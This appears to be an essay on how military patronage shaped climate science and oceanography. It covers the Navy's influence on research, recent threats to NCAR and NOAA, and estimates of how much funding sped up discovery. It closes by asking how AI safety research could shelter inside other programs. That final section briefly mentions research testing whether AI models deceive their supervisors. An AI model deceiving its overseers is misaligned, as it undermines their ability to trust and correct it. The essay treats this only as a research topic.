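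The administration's budget for 2026 went further and proposed to abolish NOAA's research office, which runs GFDL. Some of the office's weather research would move to the National Weather Service. UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* (2025) warned that the government also planned to stop funding Mauna Loa and much of the country's greenhouse gas monitoring. But in January 2026 Congress passed a budget that kept the research office open and rejected most of the cuts proposed for NASA's science.

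In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the NSF would break up NCAR. He called the center a major source of "climate alarmism" but said that vital work such as weather research would move elsewhere.

At the start of June 2026 a federal judge ruled against the plan, though only temporarily (Paterson and Turner, 2026, *Why a federal judge handed NCAR’s supporters a (temporary) victory in court*). On August 20 the Environmental Defense Fund filed another lawsuit (SEJ, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). It argues that the administration has no authority to close a center that helps people prepare for storms (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*).

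Both sides therefore based their arguments on the host's mission. NCAR's defenders pointed to storms because almost everyone wants better warnings of them. Vought answered that the government could keep the weather research and drop the rest. The Weather Bureau had done much the same to Keeling in 1963, and the Mansfield Amendment forced the Pentagon to do it to its basic research. A host's need protects only the work that the host cannot get without its climate scientists. That should cover much of the work at GFDL, because forecasts and climate simulations share much of their code. It covers much less of greenhouse gas monitoring, which does not improve next week's forecast.

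The threat did harm even while the courts and Congress were resisting it. Researchers can plan for a small budget but not for one that may disappear. *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026) reported that the damage to NCAR might already be done. *White House's top science goal is ignorance* (Gongloff, 2026), an opinion column, said the uncertainty had stopped research and driven away scientists who might never come back. Burns had made a similar complaint in 1981.

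In 1981 climate research was safer with several host agencies than with one, because each agency made its own decisions. When the Energy Department stopped funding Hansen, NASA still employed him, just as the NSF had helped Keeling when the Weather Bureau stopped funding him. In 2025 the White House opposed climate research at NASA, NOAA and the NSF at the same time, so a scientist who lost funding from one agency had little hope of getting it from another.

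Congress was the main protection left. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) argues that the NSF's standing in the executive branch had collapsed, while the congressional committees that set its budget never stopped defending it. Widder spent his career making the case for the NSF, but his account fits what happened at NOAA and NASA. Scientists inside a host agency still needed people outside it who knew what work they did and were willing to fund it.

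## Did Navy money narrow what oceanographers studied?

Navy money probably narrowed American oceanography, and the clearest loss was in the study of marine life. It also paid for deep-ocean research that climate scientists later needed. It is harder to say whether the money delayed oceanographers' interest in climate change, because many of them looked down on the study of slow changes in the sea before the Navy became their main funder.

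### An argument about physicists

Historians first debated this question about physics. The military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020). Those figures come from a 1987 paper by the historian Paul Forman, who argued that the money had caused "a qualitative change" in the purpose and character of physics. He thought physicists had gone from trying to understand nature to mostly developing techniques and gadgets for national security. They believed they were still choosing their own problems, a belief Forman called "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*).

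Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957. But he said that physics flourished and diversified under them, including particle physics, which had much less to do with weapons than electronics did. He also wrote that "physics is what physicists do", which means there was no proper course for military money to divert them from.

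Wang's own example gives Kevles some support. In April 1957 physicists at Stanford asked three federal agencies for $78 million to build a two-mile particle accelerator, and their proposal gave little reason for it beyond its value to their field. Privately they hoped the money would come from the Office of Naval Research, because that office gave universities more freedom than the Atomic Energy Commission did. But this doesn't really answer Forman, because a physicist can have a lot of freedom inside a field that the military has enlarged for its own reasons.

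Doel reports that another historian, John Krige, criticized both men. Krige thought that Forman was wrong to treat government money as government control, and that Kevles left historians with no way to ask what was special about the Cold War. Forman had also asked what kind of science military sponsorship produced, and historians of the earth sciences took up that question.

Historians have disagreed about how military funding affected seismology, the study of earthquakes. The Defense Department spent heavily on it from the late 1950s, and within a decade seismologists could tell earthquakes from nuclear tests. Kai-Henrik Barth concluded that they had kept control of their discipline. Michael Aaron Dennis answered that seismologists had always worked on practical problems such as prospecting and earthquake prediction, so there was "no field to distort". Anyone who says that money distorted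 oceanography likewise has to explain what oceanography would have been without it.

### Six kinds of influence

In *Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes, a historian who trained as a geologist, describes the Navy's funding of oceanography as "both enabling and constricting". The funding produced a great deal of knowledge, but also what she calls domains of ignorance, subjects that scientists left unstudied because their main funder had no use for them. She used archives and interviews from the three main centers of American ocean research: Scripps, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory.

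Two philosophers, Watkins and Ohnesorge, in their review *Science on a Mission*, sort her cases into six kinds of influence.

| What the funder can influence | Example from oceanography |
|---|---|
| Which questions scientists pursue | The dispute at Woods Hole and the neglect of marine biology |
| How they picture what they study | The ocean as something that carries sound |
| Who can see the data | Secret maps of the seafloor |
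| Which instruments they build | The submersible *Alvin* |
| Which policies they recommend | Putting nuclear waste in the seabed |
| How they describe their own work | Later histories of *Alvin* |

The nuclear waste case is the least useful for judging the Navy. A senior administrator at Woods Hole promoted disposal in the seabed, and disputed or ignored evidence that movement of the seafloor might make it unsafe. If he had succeeded, the government would presumably have funded his research. But any scientist who hopes to sell the government a service faces this temptation, with or without Navy funding.

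### The revolt at Woods Hole

A group of oceanographers at Woods Hole, including Henry Stommel, a leading theorist of ocean currents, complained at the time that the Navy had too much influence over the institution's priorities. They believed Woods Hole was drifting away from the basic research it had been founded to do.

In *L'océan sous surveillance*, Jouvenet (2022) explains that the managers presented the Navy connection as modern and practical. The rebels wanted to understand the sea in all its physical, chemical and biological complexity, and they feared that scientists who kept to their assigned missions would stop making unexpected discoveries. They also disliked the military habit, inherited from the wartime atomic bomb project, of telling each person only what he needed for his job.

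The revolt is good evidence that some well-placed scientists felt pressured, but weaker evidence that the pressure changed their results. Stommel's own best-known theory grew out of a Navy problem.

### What sonar did for the deep ocean

The thermocline is the zone between warm surface water and the cold water below, where temperature falls quickly with depth. Sound travels more slowly in colder water, so the thermocline bends sonar beams downward and can leave places where submarines are hard to detect. The Navy therefore paid for many expeditions to measure temperature and salinity below the surface. It needed repeated measurements because conditions changed with the time of day and the season.

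Oceanographers also wanted to know why the thermocline existed. Heat from the surface slowly moves down, and over centuries it should warm the deep water and blur the boundary unless something keeps supplying cold water from below. Stommel and his colleague Arnold Arons proposed that water chilled near the poles sinks, spreads along the bottom and rises very slowly across most of the ocean.

Their model also predicted where the deep water would flow. Water rising toward the thermocline stretches the column of deep water beneath it. A stretched column has to spin faster, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms, and it gains that spin from the Earth's rotation by drifting toward the nearest pole. If most of the deep ocean is drifting toward the poles, the cold water has to flow away from them somewhere else. In the model it does so in narrow, fast currents along the western sides of the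 oceans.

According to Watkins and Ohnesorge, Oreskes credits the Navy with directing attention to "an aspect of the ocean that just about everyone else had ignored". The deep circulation largely determines how fast the sea takes up heat and carbon dioxide, and Revelle's Navy contracts had led him to the same question. In this case a military need pushed scientists toward a subject essential to climate research.

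A later example came in 1965, when Stommel and a Soviet oceanographer, Konstantin Fedorov, worked together on a ship in the Indian Ocean and studied thin layers and small eddies that older instruments had averaged out. Hamblin (2014) notes in *Seeing the Oceans in the Shadow of Bergen Values* that both countries' navies were deeply interested because such layers affect sonar. Fedorov later helped make them a major research subject in the Soviet Union.

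### Secret maps of the seafloor

The Navy wanted to know where the ridges and trenches on the seafloor were, but to keep this from the Soviet Union. Only US citizens could get clearance to see the classified data, and those with clearance could not discuss it with other scientists. Some oceanographers got around this by publishing coarser maps that showed the overall shape of the seafloor but hid the exact depths. Doel says that frustration with secrecy also inspired Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen's map of the ocean basins, first published in 1957, which shows the seafloor as a landscape.

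Oreskes argues that this secrecy delayed plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of large moving plates. According to Jouvenet, her reasoning is that scientists establish facts by arguing over evidence, and the geologists best able to interpret the Navy's data could not see them. Almost all historians of the theory agree that defense money paid for the instruments and surveys that supplied much of its evidence. The Navy could have both helped and delayed the theory, by paying for the data and then keeping people from using them.

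It is less clear how long the delay lasted. According to the publicity for a lecture Oreskes gave in London in May 2025, the main pieces of the theory were in place by the 1930s and secrecy held it up for three decades. Milsom, writing on his own website, calls it "pure fantasy" to suggest that the Navy had good enough maps in the mid-1930s, though the publicity did not quite make that claim.

His other objections are harder to answer. Some of the best evidence for moving plates came from magnetic stripes on the seafloor. New rock forms at the mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and moves away on both sides. The field reverses from time to time, so the rock forms strips magnetized in opposite directions. The instruments needed to detect these strips did not exist before the Second World War. Evidence from earthquakes became convincing only in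 the 1960s, after governments set up a standardized worldwide network of seismographs, largely to monitor nuclear tests.

The secret data that Jouvenet describes date from the 1950s and 1960s, and geologists had widely accepted the theory by the end of the 1960s. Secrecy may well have delayed its acceptance by some years, but the delay can hardly have been as long as thirty years.

The first survey to map the stripes also shows that the Navy did not control everything. According to Milsom, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey had planned it only to measure depths. Revelle paid for the magnetic measurements from his discretionary budget at Scripps. In *Even underwater, money talks*, Prescod-Weinstein (2022) concludes from Oreskes's book that influential people could sometimes decide what military funding produced. Revelle's decision fits that view, although he could spend this money as he liked.

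### *Alvin* and the giant squid

Woods Hole used Navy money to operate *Alvin*, a small submersible that carries people to the deep seafloor. According to Oreskes's account, summarized in *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Navy wanted *Alvin* for salvaging things from deep water and for learning how the seafloor affects underwater sound. In January 1966, for example, an American bomber collided with another plane and a hydrogen bomb fell into the Mediterranean. Recovering the bomb from a depth of 870 meters took 80 days. Oreskes's account is very different from the usual story, which is that scientists wanted *Alvin* to search for hot springs along the mid-ocean ridges, where the Earth's crust is thin.

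For its first three years *Alvin* did only this kind of work, and oceanographers showed no interest in using it for basic research. Oreskes called it "a solution in search of a problem". In the 1970s French and American scientists used it to explore a ridge west of the Azores and found a rugged, volcanically active landscape where many people had imagined a quiet plain. Later dives found hot springs surrounded by animals whose food chain depends on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

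*Alvin* led to one of the great discoveries in marine biology. But Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* notes that this happened only after other agencies had begun funding its dives. In 1965, the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin* to study giant squid, but the Navy refused. A Japanese team took the first pictures of a live giant squid underwater in 2004.

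One rejected proposal proves little by itself, because every funder turns down work and Aldrich might have spent weeks on the seafloor without seeing a squid. But the refusal fits a wider pattern. According to Jouvenet, Oreskes found that projects ended when they no longer seemed useful to the Navy, even if scientists insisted that the work had intellectual value.

### Blue paint and white paint

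Oceanographers had a running joke that they painted their projects blue, meaning that they told the Navy that research they already wanted to do had military value. If the joke was accurate, the scientists were using the Navy and lost little by taking its money.

Oreskes argues that oceanographers more often did work that the Navy wanted for its own reasons, and later described it as driven by curiosity. Her main evidence is that most histories of the submersible *Alvin* leave out the first three years, as did people she interviewed. Some of these omissions may be innocent, since a list of scientific dives has no need to include a search for a bomb. But that would not explain the story that scientists had *Alvin* built to find hot springs, which reverses the order of events.

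Watkins and Ohnesorge suggest that scientists may have deceived themselves because they valued basic research so highly, or may have wanted to seem trustworthy. Many also shared the Navy's anti-communism, so its priorities did not feel like outside pressure. Tuboly quotes Oreskes's conclusion that "the extrinsically motivated became the intrinsically interesting". A student who joined a Navy-funded laboratory in the 1950s could sincerely have come to think that underwater sound was the most interesting problem in the sea, and so would have had no need to disguise his work.

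If Oreskes is right, historians should be careful with scientists' memories of why they did their research, including those of climate scientists such as Plass, who said he had taken up carbon dioxide on his own initiative. Letters and progress reports from the time are usually better evidence, but they have the opposite bias, because scientists writing to the Navy had a reason to make their work sound useful. Watkins and Ohnesorge also see a problem for philosophers who think values can legitimately influence research if scientists are open about them, because scientists cannot be open about influences they no longer notice.

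### A thermometer made of sound

By the 1990s the Navy was spending much less on oceanography, and oceanographers were looking for new sponsors and a new purpose. One of their plans, the Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate, would have used what they had learned from submarine warfare to measure global warming.

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters per second, and about 4 meters per second faster for each degree of warming. Over 5,000 km, the journey takes:

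5,000,000 m ÷ 1,500 m/s ≈ 3,333 seconds, or about 56 minutes

If the water along the whole path warms by a tenth of a degree, the speed of sound rises to 1,500.4 meters per second and the pulse arrives about 0.9 seconds earlier, a difference oceanographers could easily measure. The pulse averages the temperature over an entire ocean basin, while a ship's thermometer records one place at one moment, and a passing eddy can change its reading by much more than a tenth of a degree.

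The method needed loud sounds, repeated for years. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the sounds might harm whales and other marine mammals, and the oceanographers had no good evidence that they would not. In Science News, Oreskes calls the effect of underwater sound on marine life "a domain of ignorance". The Navy had paid for a little research on marine mammals, but Doel describes it as narrow. It had supported studies of how well the animals detect sound, and of where whales migrate, so that nobody would mistake them for enemy submarines. The Navy had much less reason to find out whether its own equipment was hurting them.

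The oceanographers made things worse by dismissing their critics as emotional and scientifically ignorant, although some of the critics were marine biologists. Jouvenet says a California court's ruling against the oceanographers came as a shock. Before they could go ahead, they had to study the effects on marine mammals. They eventually got some years of measurements in the North Pacific, but never the permanent worldwide network they wanted.

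The oceanographers' ignorance of biology was one of several problems. According to Issues in Science and Technology, climate scientists and policy experts also called the experiment superfluous, because the evidence for warming was already overwhelming. And oceanographers had little practice in dealing with the public, because they had long relied on one generous sponsor. But the episode is still Oreskes's best evidence of a lasting gap in knowledge, because oceanographers could not answer a basic question about their own method twenty years after the Navy began to cut back in the 1970s.

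### Did the Navy delay research on climate?

Oreskes also makes the larger claim that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, and that the Navy's priorities stopped them. According to Tuboly's summary of her evidence, some oceanographers saw by the mid-1950s that the sea was important to the climate, but the Navy wasn't particularly interested and kept spending its money on submarines and underwater communication. Oceanographers joined climate research late, when they had become less dependent on the Navy.

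Some of the history of carbon dioxide research supports her. Revelle had to look outside the Navy for most of the money to start a long-term record of the gas, and Kirk Bryan built his ocean model at a Weather Bureau laboratory. In 1978, after three decades of Navy funding, studying the ocean's uptake of carbon dioxide was still the most expensive item in the Energy Department's research plan.

Hamblin, writing before Oreskes's book appeared, suggests that the lack of interest came instead from what he calls Bergen values, after the Norwegian institute where many leading oceanographers had studied. These oceanographers wanted to predict the sea's movements with equations, as Vilhelm Bjerknes had proposed for the weather, and regarded the patient recording of change over time as old-fashioned. Climatology had an especially low reputation. A climatologist complained in 1955 that in at least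 one country "the old, the halt, and the infirm" could get jobs in the climatological branch, while able-bodied men became forecasters.

The timing supports Hamblin. Scripps hired the Norwegian oceanographer Harald Sverdrup as its director in 1936, before the Navy's money arrived. George McEwen, who made long-range seasonal forecasts from climate statistics, already taught physical oceanography there, but Sverdrup gradually moved him out of teaching it. Sverdrup wanted Revelle, who had also studied in Norway, to succeed him. Revelle told his students to ask questions of the sea and not just measure it.

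These habits affected what American scientists noticed. After the fallout accident of 1954, Japanese scientists began measuring how much radioactivity was building up in the Pacific. American oceanographers saw little point in such measurements unless they helped trace currents, and some, including Revelle, suggested dumping radioactive debris in the sea for that purpose. The Japanese scientists asked how people were changing the ocean, which is also the question behind research on global warming. But the Japanese public was afraid to eat fish, so the difference may have had as much to do with what the public wanted as with what interested the scientists.

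Hamblin and Oreskes could both be right. The Navy liked the Bergen approach because it promised useful predictions, and Navy money gave that approach far more resources and influence. For marine biology, though, Oreskes has the better explanation. Scandinavian oceanographers had always been interested in fish. Johan Hjort, a Norwegian fisheries scientist, linked changes in fish populations to ocean currents, and the US Bureau of Fisheries sponsored a similar study of the Gulf of Maine from 1912 to 1924. Scripps did move away from laboratory biology under Sverdrup, but a scientist who shared his values would have had much more reason to study marine life working for a fisheries agency than working for the Navy.

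Tuboly says that Oreskes resists asking what oceanography would have become without the Navy, because the question assumes that a science has a natural course. That is reasonable, but saying that climate research was "delayed" requires comparing it with some alternative. Without Navy money, oceanography might have stayed close to its tiny prewar size, and it could not have done much for climate research then either. With the same money from a civilian agency, it might have turned to climate sooner, but only if the agency had cared about the subject, and few did before the 1970s.

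Oreskes's claim would be much stronger if oceanographers in other countries with less military funding took up climate change earlier than the Americans did. Jouvenet finds her analysis convincing but notes that it covers only a few American institutions, and he says that work on other countries could use it as a point of comparison.

Navy-funded oceanographers accidentally left climate scientists some useful data. In the 1950s Scripps ran a series of large Pacific expeditions with naval support, and ships from many countries collected more data during the International Geophysical Year. Much of it was never analyzed, including many measurements taken by Western oceanographers, who mocked their Soviet colleagues for collecting data with no question in mind. Hamblin points out that these old readings now form a record of how the sea has changed, if anyone is willing to work out how to interpret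 data from obsolete instruments and data systems.

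## How much did military money speed up climate science?

Military money probably brought the main findings about carbon dioxide forward by a few years to a decade. Nobody can measure this, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the armed services had paid for nothing. The answer also depends on what else would have been different. Without military money, climate scientists would still have had the National Science Foundation, which Congress enlarged after Sputnik, but they might not have had that either if there had been no Cold War.

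### A few percent of $50 million

In the mid-1960s federal agencies together spent about $50 million a year on meteorological research, a few percent of it on climate change. If "a few" means 2 to 5, climate change received $1 million to $2.5 million a year. Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements cost roughly $100,000 a year, according to AIP, so the money was enough for 10 to 25 projects of that size.

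The sums were smaller still in the 1950s, when the armed services mattered most. Meteorological research spending grew sixfold in real terms between 1958 and 1967, or about 22% a year. That growth implies a 1958 total of roughly $10 million to $15 million in mid-1960s dollars. If climate change research had the same share then, it received a few hundred thousand dollars that year.

Much of the growth came from civilian funding. The National Science Foundation reported spending $23.6 million on atmospheric research in fiscal 1966, nearly half of the $50 million if both figures cover the same kinds of spending.

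In 1974 the government spent less than $20 million on climate research, or about $13 million in mid-1960s dollars. Some of the increase since the 1960s probably reflects a broader definition of climate research. The Pentagon's Nile Blue program had a budget of $3 million in the early 1970s, so the military share was still noticeable. The National Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Climatic Change* (1975) recommended doubling the total, then doubling it again by 1980.

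A civilian agency could have afforded sums like these. But *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research*, a study of how other scientists used Keeling's papers, quotes Weart's observation that "no agency felt responsible" for a climate study that might run for many years. The budget figures leave out most of what the armed services contributed, because Revelle's and Plass's contracts were for other subjects.

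### What half the support means

In an essay for the American Institute of Physics, Spencer Weart credits the sharp rise in government funding, especially from military agencies, with making the climate research of the 1950s possible. But in his history for the institute, he says it was "only by chance" that some government projects turned out to be useful for studying greenhouse warming. He also estimates there, while discussing carbon-14 dating, that about half the support for almost all nonmilitary research in the United States was at least indirectly related to military needs.

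These views are compatible. If an agency funds enough geophysics, some of it will probably be relevant to the climate, even if nobody can predict which projects will be.

But losing half the support would not necessarily have halved the speed of research. A scientist who loses half his money might find another funder, work more slowly or give up. And some of the military's help never appeared in a research budget. For example, the Weather Bureau and the National Bureau of Standards shared the cost of the Mauna Loa observatory, but the armed services helped build the road. Keeling's gas analyzers came from an industry of small firms that had grown on government orders during the Second World War and later sold instruments to factories.

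The armed services also trained people. During the war the University of Chicago's meteorology department put about 1,700 students through one-year courses, mostly to supply the military with forecasters. Elsewhere the Army Air Corps trained Edward Lorenz, who had planned to be a mathematician, as a weather forecaster. He later showed why tiny errors eventually ruin any forecast. Reid Bryson, a geology student, also learned forecasting in the wartime service, then started a meteorology department at the University of Wisconsin. In 1962 the NSF paid for a climate research center there, which would count as civilian in a tally of grants despite Bryson's military training.

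Transport and bases were the hardest things to replace. Doel describes Camp Century, a nuclear-powered base under the Greenland ice that served as cover for a secret Army plan to keep nuclear missiles in tunnels. Scientists there drilled deep ice cores that provided important evidence about past climates. A civilian agency might have paid for the drill but is unlikely to have built the base.

Keeling's first sign of rising carbon dioxide came from Antarctica in late 1958, and he depended on the Navy to work there. Without the Navy, he would have relied on Mauna Loa, where his instrument had started running that March. He would probably have found the rise there too, perhaps a year or two later.

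### What other countries did

Scandinavian scientists set out to monitor carbon dioxide before Keeling did, without American military money. At a 1954 conference in Stockholm, scientists discussed how the air carries gases that crops need. They wanted a network of stations to measure these gases, starting with carbon dioxide, partly because it might alter the climate. Educational institutions paid for 15 stations.

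The network didn't produce a useful global figure because a nearby forest, a factory or even a flock of sheep could change the readings. One expert admitted that it seemed "almost hopeless" to estimate the total in the atmosphere this way. More money for the same stations would not have helped much, because the scientists needed cleaner sites and a more accurate method.

They eventually found the flaws in their technique, but their sites still caught winds from farms and the sea. Keeling thought that without his own work "many years might have passed" before anyone had data as good as Mauna Loa's. He was not a neutral judge, but simple arithmetic supports his claim. Carbon dioxide was rising by about 1 part per million a year. If a network's yearly average could be wrong by 10 parts per million, for example, the network would need at least a decade to show a clear rise. However, most of the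 money for Keeling's measurements was civilian, so losing military support would account for only part of this delay.

Swedish scientists did better with theory. Only two years after Revelle and Suess, Bolin and Eriksson gave a much clearer explanation of why seawater takes up so little extra carbon dioxide, but they were building on the American work. The three American teams had used carbon-14 to estimate how quickly the sea absorbs the gas. They exchanged ideas and used much the same data and methods, so if one team had lost its funding, the others could probably still have made the estimate. But all three depended on the armed services or the AEC, so losing all military and nuclear money might have stopped the whole line of work.

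In Leningrad, Mikhail Budyko showed how much a scientist could do without a large computer. In 1969 he published a climate model in *Tellus*, a Swedish journal, that balanced the heat in each band of latitude:

absorbed sunlight = heat radiated to space + heat carried to other latitudes

Cold bands have ice, which reflects sunlight, so a little cooling can spread the ice and cause more cooling. In Budyko's calculation, a drop of about 1.6% in sunlight was enough to freeze the whole planet. William Sellers, at the University of Arizona, published a similar model the same year.

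Budyko's model helped convince scientists that the climate could be unstable. But he estimated the heat radiated to space with a formula fitted to observations, so scientists could not use the model to calculate from physics how much heat extra carbon dioxide would trap. For that, they needed radiation calculations like those Plass and Manabe had made.

Britain's Meteorological Office published a five-layer general circulation model in 1972, seven years after Smagorinsky's laboratory described its nine-layer model. British modelers could read the American papers and might have taken longer without them. Hubert Lamb, also at the Office, was collecting old weather records from as many times and places as he could. The American Institute of Physics credits his program with helping to turn historical climatology into basic research.

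Britain is a poor example of research without military patronage, because the Meteorological Office belonged to the Air Ministry and then, from 1964, to the Ministry of Defence. Other countries have the same problem. Doel notes that Soviet and other military leaders valued the earth sciences for the same reasons as American ones. *Sword, Shield and Buoys* (Turchetti 2012), a history of a NATO committee on ocean research, shows that naval commands played a key part in creating the committee because they wanted to track submarines. These countries can show what scientists did without much American military money, but not what they would have done without any military money.

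### The contracts nobody remembers

Historians of climate science start with the discoveries and work back to whoever paid for them, which makes military funding look more productive than it was. Suppose the Navy paid for a thousand projects and five of them helped to explain global warming. A history of global warming will describe the five. To judge the Navy's effect, one would also need to know what the scientists on the other 995 would have studied if they had not been working for the Navy, since some might have studied the climate.

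The Defense Department still had about 6,600 research projects in 1970, and histories of climate science mention only a few of the department's contracts. Scientists also made proposals that no agency funded, and others probably never wrote theirs because they knew they would be turned down. Unfunded and unwritten proposals leave little trace in the archives.

Weart acknowledges that his account is selective. In an essay on scientific research for the American Institute of Physics, he says he connected about a thousand of the most important papers on climate change. For each of these, about ten others were nearly as important, and for each of those, at least ten more turned out to matter less. That makes more than 100,000 publications. He says his history gives "a clearer picture than scientists could see at the time".

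Citation counts from the period would not solve the problem. *Slow reception* found that other scientists cited Keeling's main papers surprisingly little, given how important they now seem. It suggests several reasons, including the low status of routine measurement, early interest in global cooling, and scientists' habit of mentioning his results without citing the papers.

The selection problem can also hide benefits. A forgotten Navy project may have trained a student who later built a climate model, or improved an instrument that someone else used. So historians cannot correct for the problem just by reducing their estimate of military patronage's value by a fixed amount.

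### What nobody paid for

Some of the missing research needed no ships or computers. In January 1958 the reporters Phil Yeager and John Stark wrote in Washington's *Sunday Star* about what would happen if scientists became certain that carbon dioxide was warming the planet. They expected regulations that would clash with free enterprise, and thought ordinary international agreements might not be enough. They wrote that penalties would be "sure to foster great heat and controversy". According to the American Institute of Physics, hardly anyone else raised such questions for decades.

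Economists and political scientists could have started work on climate policy in 1958, but no agency had a reason to hire them, because neither the Navy nor the Weather Bureau had to decide how much coal the country should burn.

The first request for more support came from a private organization, the Conservation Foundation, which brought together Keeling, Plass, Eriksson and a few other experts in 1963. The experts warned that carbon dioxide might double in the next century and warm the world by about 4 °C, with serious coastal flooding. They asked the government for steadier funding and the National Academy for a committee on atmospheric change.

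Three years later the Academy's panel on weather modification complained that the subject had "no single natural advocate in the Federal structure". Carbon cycle research suffered badly from this because it had no budget of its own. Agencies also designed their weather observations mainly for daily forecasts, which do not need records that stay comparable for decades.

Congress did pay for a large atmospheric study when it had a particular decision to make. In the early 1970s it funded the Climatic Impact Assessment Program to find out how a fleet of supersonic airliners would harm the atmosphere. More than a thousand scientists worked on it over three years. They could not rule out effects on the weather and produced data useful to climate research, but the program ended without becoming a lasting source of money.

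Carbon dioxide had no such deadline. In 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, warned in a memo that warming might raise the sea by ten feet. Two years later Nixon's science advisers proposed six global and ten regional monitoring stations. Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers’ Climate Research Plan* reports that the plan would have cost $23 million in 1974, more than the government spent on all climate research that year. The government never carried out the plan, although an existing budget for monitoring the climate roughly quadrupled between 1971 and 1975 as public concern about pollution grew.

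In 1979 a scientist told an official that warming might cause problems in fifty years. The official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine."

Blaming military patrons for these gaps would be unfair, because civilian agencies and most scientists were just as focused on the short term. The scientists who did study climate change had no organization to lobby for them. According to the American Institute of Physics, even in the mid-1970s it would have been hard to find a hundred able scientists who worked consistently on climate change.

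### From no delay to ten years

About two-thirds of the papers from 1940 to 1960 that Weart cites came from the United States. If half the support for those papers depended on military needs, military money accounts for about a third of the total:

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

This is a crude estimate, partly because Weart chose the papers and meant his "half" as a rough figure for American research in general. But it allows a calculation. Military money mattered most in the 20 years or so after 1945. If research loses a fraction *f* of its support and slows down in proportion, 20 years of work takes longer by:

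delay = 20 years × f ÷ (1 − f)

| If military money had disappeared | Share of research lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian funders replace all of it | None | None |
| Civilian funders replace half of it | One-sixth | 4 years |
| Civilian funders replace none of it | One-third | 10 years |

Before Sputnik, civilian funders probably could not have replaced much of the military money, because the NSF was still small and the Weather Bureau neglected climatology. Afterwards they could have replaced more. If they had replaced none of it until 1957 and half of it from then until 1965, climate science would have been delayed by roughly 8 years, about 6 from the first period and 1.6 from the second.

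The true figure could be lower. Without military money, scientists might have given up their least useful projects first. Or the armed services might have drawn people away from climate research, as Oreskes argues happened in oceanography, in which case military patronage might even have slowed climate science. The figure could also be higher, because lacking a computer or an Antarctic base can stop a project completely. If the Cold War had never happened, Congress might have expanded the NSF more slowly, and the delay could have been much longer than ten years.

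Another kind of luck may have mattered more than any of this. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, an earlier version of Weart's history, points out that most of the warming before 1940 happened to be in a region that included the United States and Europe, where most scientists lived. It suggests that people would otherwise probably have ignored the idea of global warming for another generation.

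## Under what conditions could AI safety research use the same strategy?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Some work on interpretability, which means explaining a model's behavior, often from its internal workings. Others test whether models deceive their supervisors, and still others look for ways people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

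In 2026 researchers can often get money for AI safety research under its own name, so they have little reason to put it inside another program. Shelter would matter more if AI progress stalled for some years, or if the public lost interest, while companies kept trying to build systems that nobody knew how to control. People who had warned of danger would look like alarmists, and many donors would be poorer because much of their wealth is tied to AI companies. Climate researchers were in a roughly similar position in 1955, when carbon dioxide was building up and hardly anyone would pay to study it as a danger.

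Governments could also agree to halt the most advanced AI development until researchers could show that it was safe, which might take decades. But they would then need alignment research to lift the halt, and would presumably pay for it openly.

### Six conditions

The climate cases suggest six conditions for shelter to work.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
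| The research uses the host's tools or data | Manabe's carbon dioxide calculation, which used the Weather Bureau's radiation code | Keeling's measurements, which forecasters did not use |
| Researchers have spare money and time | Revelle's general Navy contract | Military contracts under the Mansfield Amendment |
| The patron does not mind what the answer is | The Navy, on carbon dioxide | The Energy Department, which also promoted fuel made from coal |
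| Researchers can publish | Revelle and Suess's 1957 paper | The Navy's seafloor maps |
| Someone inside sees the wider meaning | Smagorinsky, who asked Manabe for the calculation | The chemistry of seawater, which nobody applied to fuel emissions for about 20 years |
| Another funder can take over later | RAND's climate model, which civilian agencies took back | The 1981 plan to study the social and economic risks of warming |

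These conditions come from a handful of cases, most of which historians remember because the research turned out to matter. Research could survive without meeting all of them. The Energy Department cared a lot about the answer on carbon dioxide, but it kept paying for the physical research because it needed the results to plan for coal. It was harder for research to survive without a second funder. Keeling's measurements and RAND's model each lost a funder and survived because another agency paid.

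### Shared tools and friendly insiders

Alignment researchers use much the same models, chips and training methods as other AI researchers, so they could share equipment with a host more easily than Revelle could with the Navy. AI companies already share some equipment with outsiders. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives independent safety researchers money, mentors and computing power.

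But results about AI may not last. Carbon dioxide still absorbs the same radiation as when Plass studied it, whereas a method for reading the internal workings of a 2026 model may not work on a 2036 model with a different design. During a stall, designs would probably change more slowly, so results would stay useful for longer. If a new kind of system then ended the stall, much of the sheltered research could become obsolete just when people needed it.

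AI safety has many more sympathetic insiders than climate research had in the 1950s, but they also need authority. Revelle could hire Suess, and Smagorinsky could assign a calculation to Manabe. A junior engineer who understands the danger usually can't hire researchers or assign them work. If interest in AI safety fades, the field will depend on senior people who still care about the problem and control a budget.

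Spare money would achieve more in some kinds of alignment research than in others. A small team can study a model that anyone may download, but studying the most capable models in detail usually requires permission from the companies that built them.

### Patrons who care about the answer

The Navy burned a lot of oil, but nobody in the 1950s expected Revelle's results to affect its ships. The organizations likely to host alignment research build AI systems or want to use them. If a researcher found that a company's new model was unsafe and that nobody knew how to fix it, the company might have to delay its most valuable product.

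The Energy Department is therefore a better comparison than the Navy. The department needed to know about carbon dioxide before relying on coal, and an AI company similarly needs to know whether its models will follow instructions. The company also has a reason to prefer reassuring results, and to prioritize studying faults that customers notice over dangers that may be years away.

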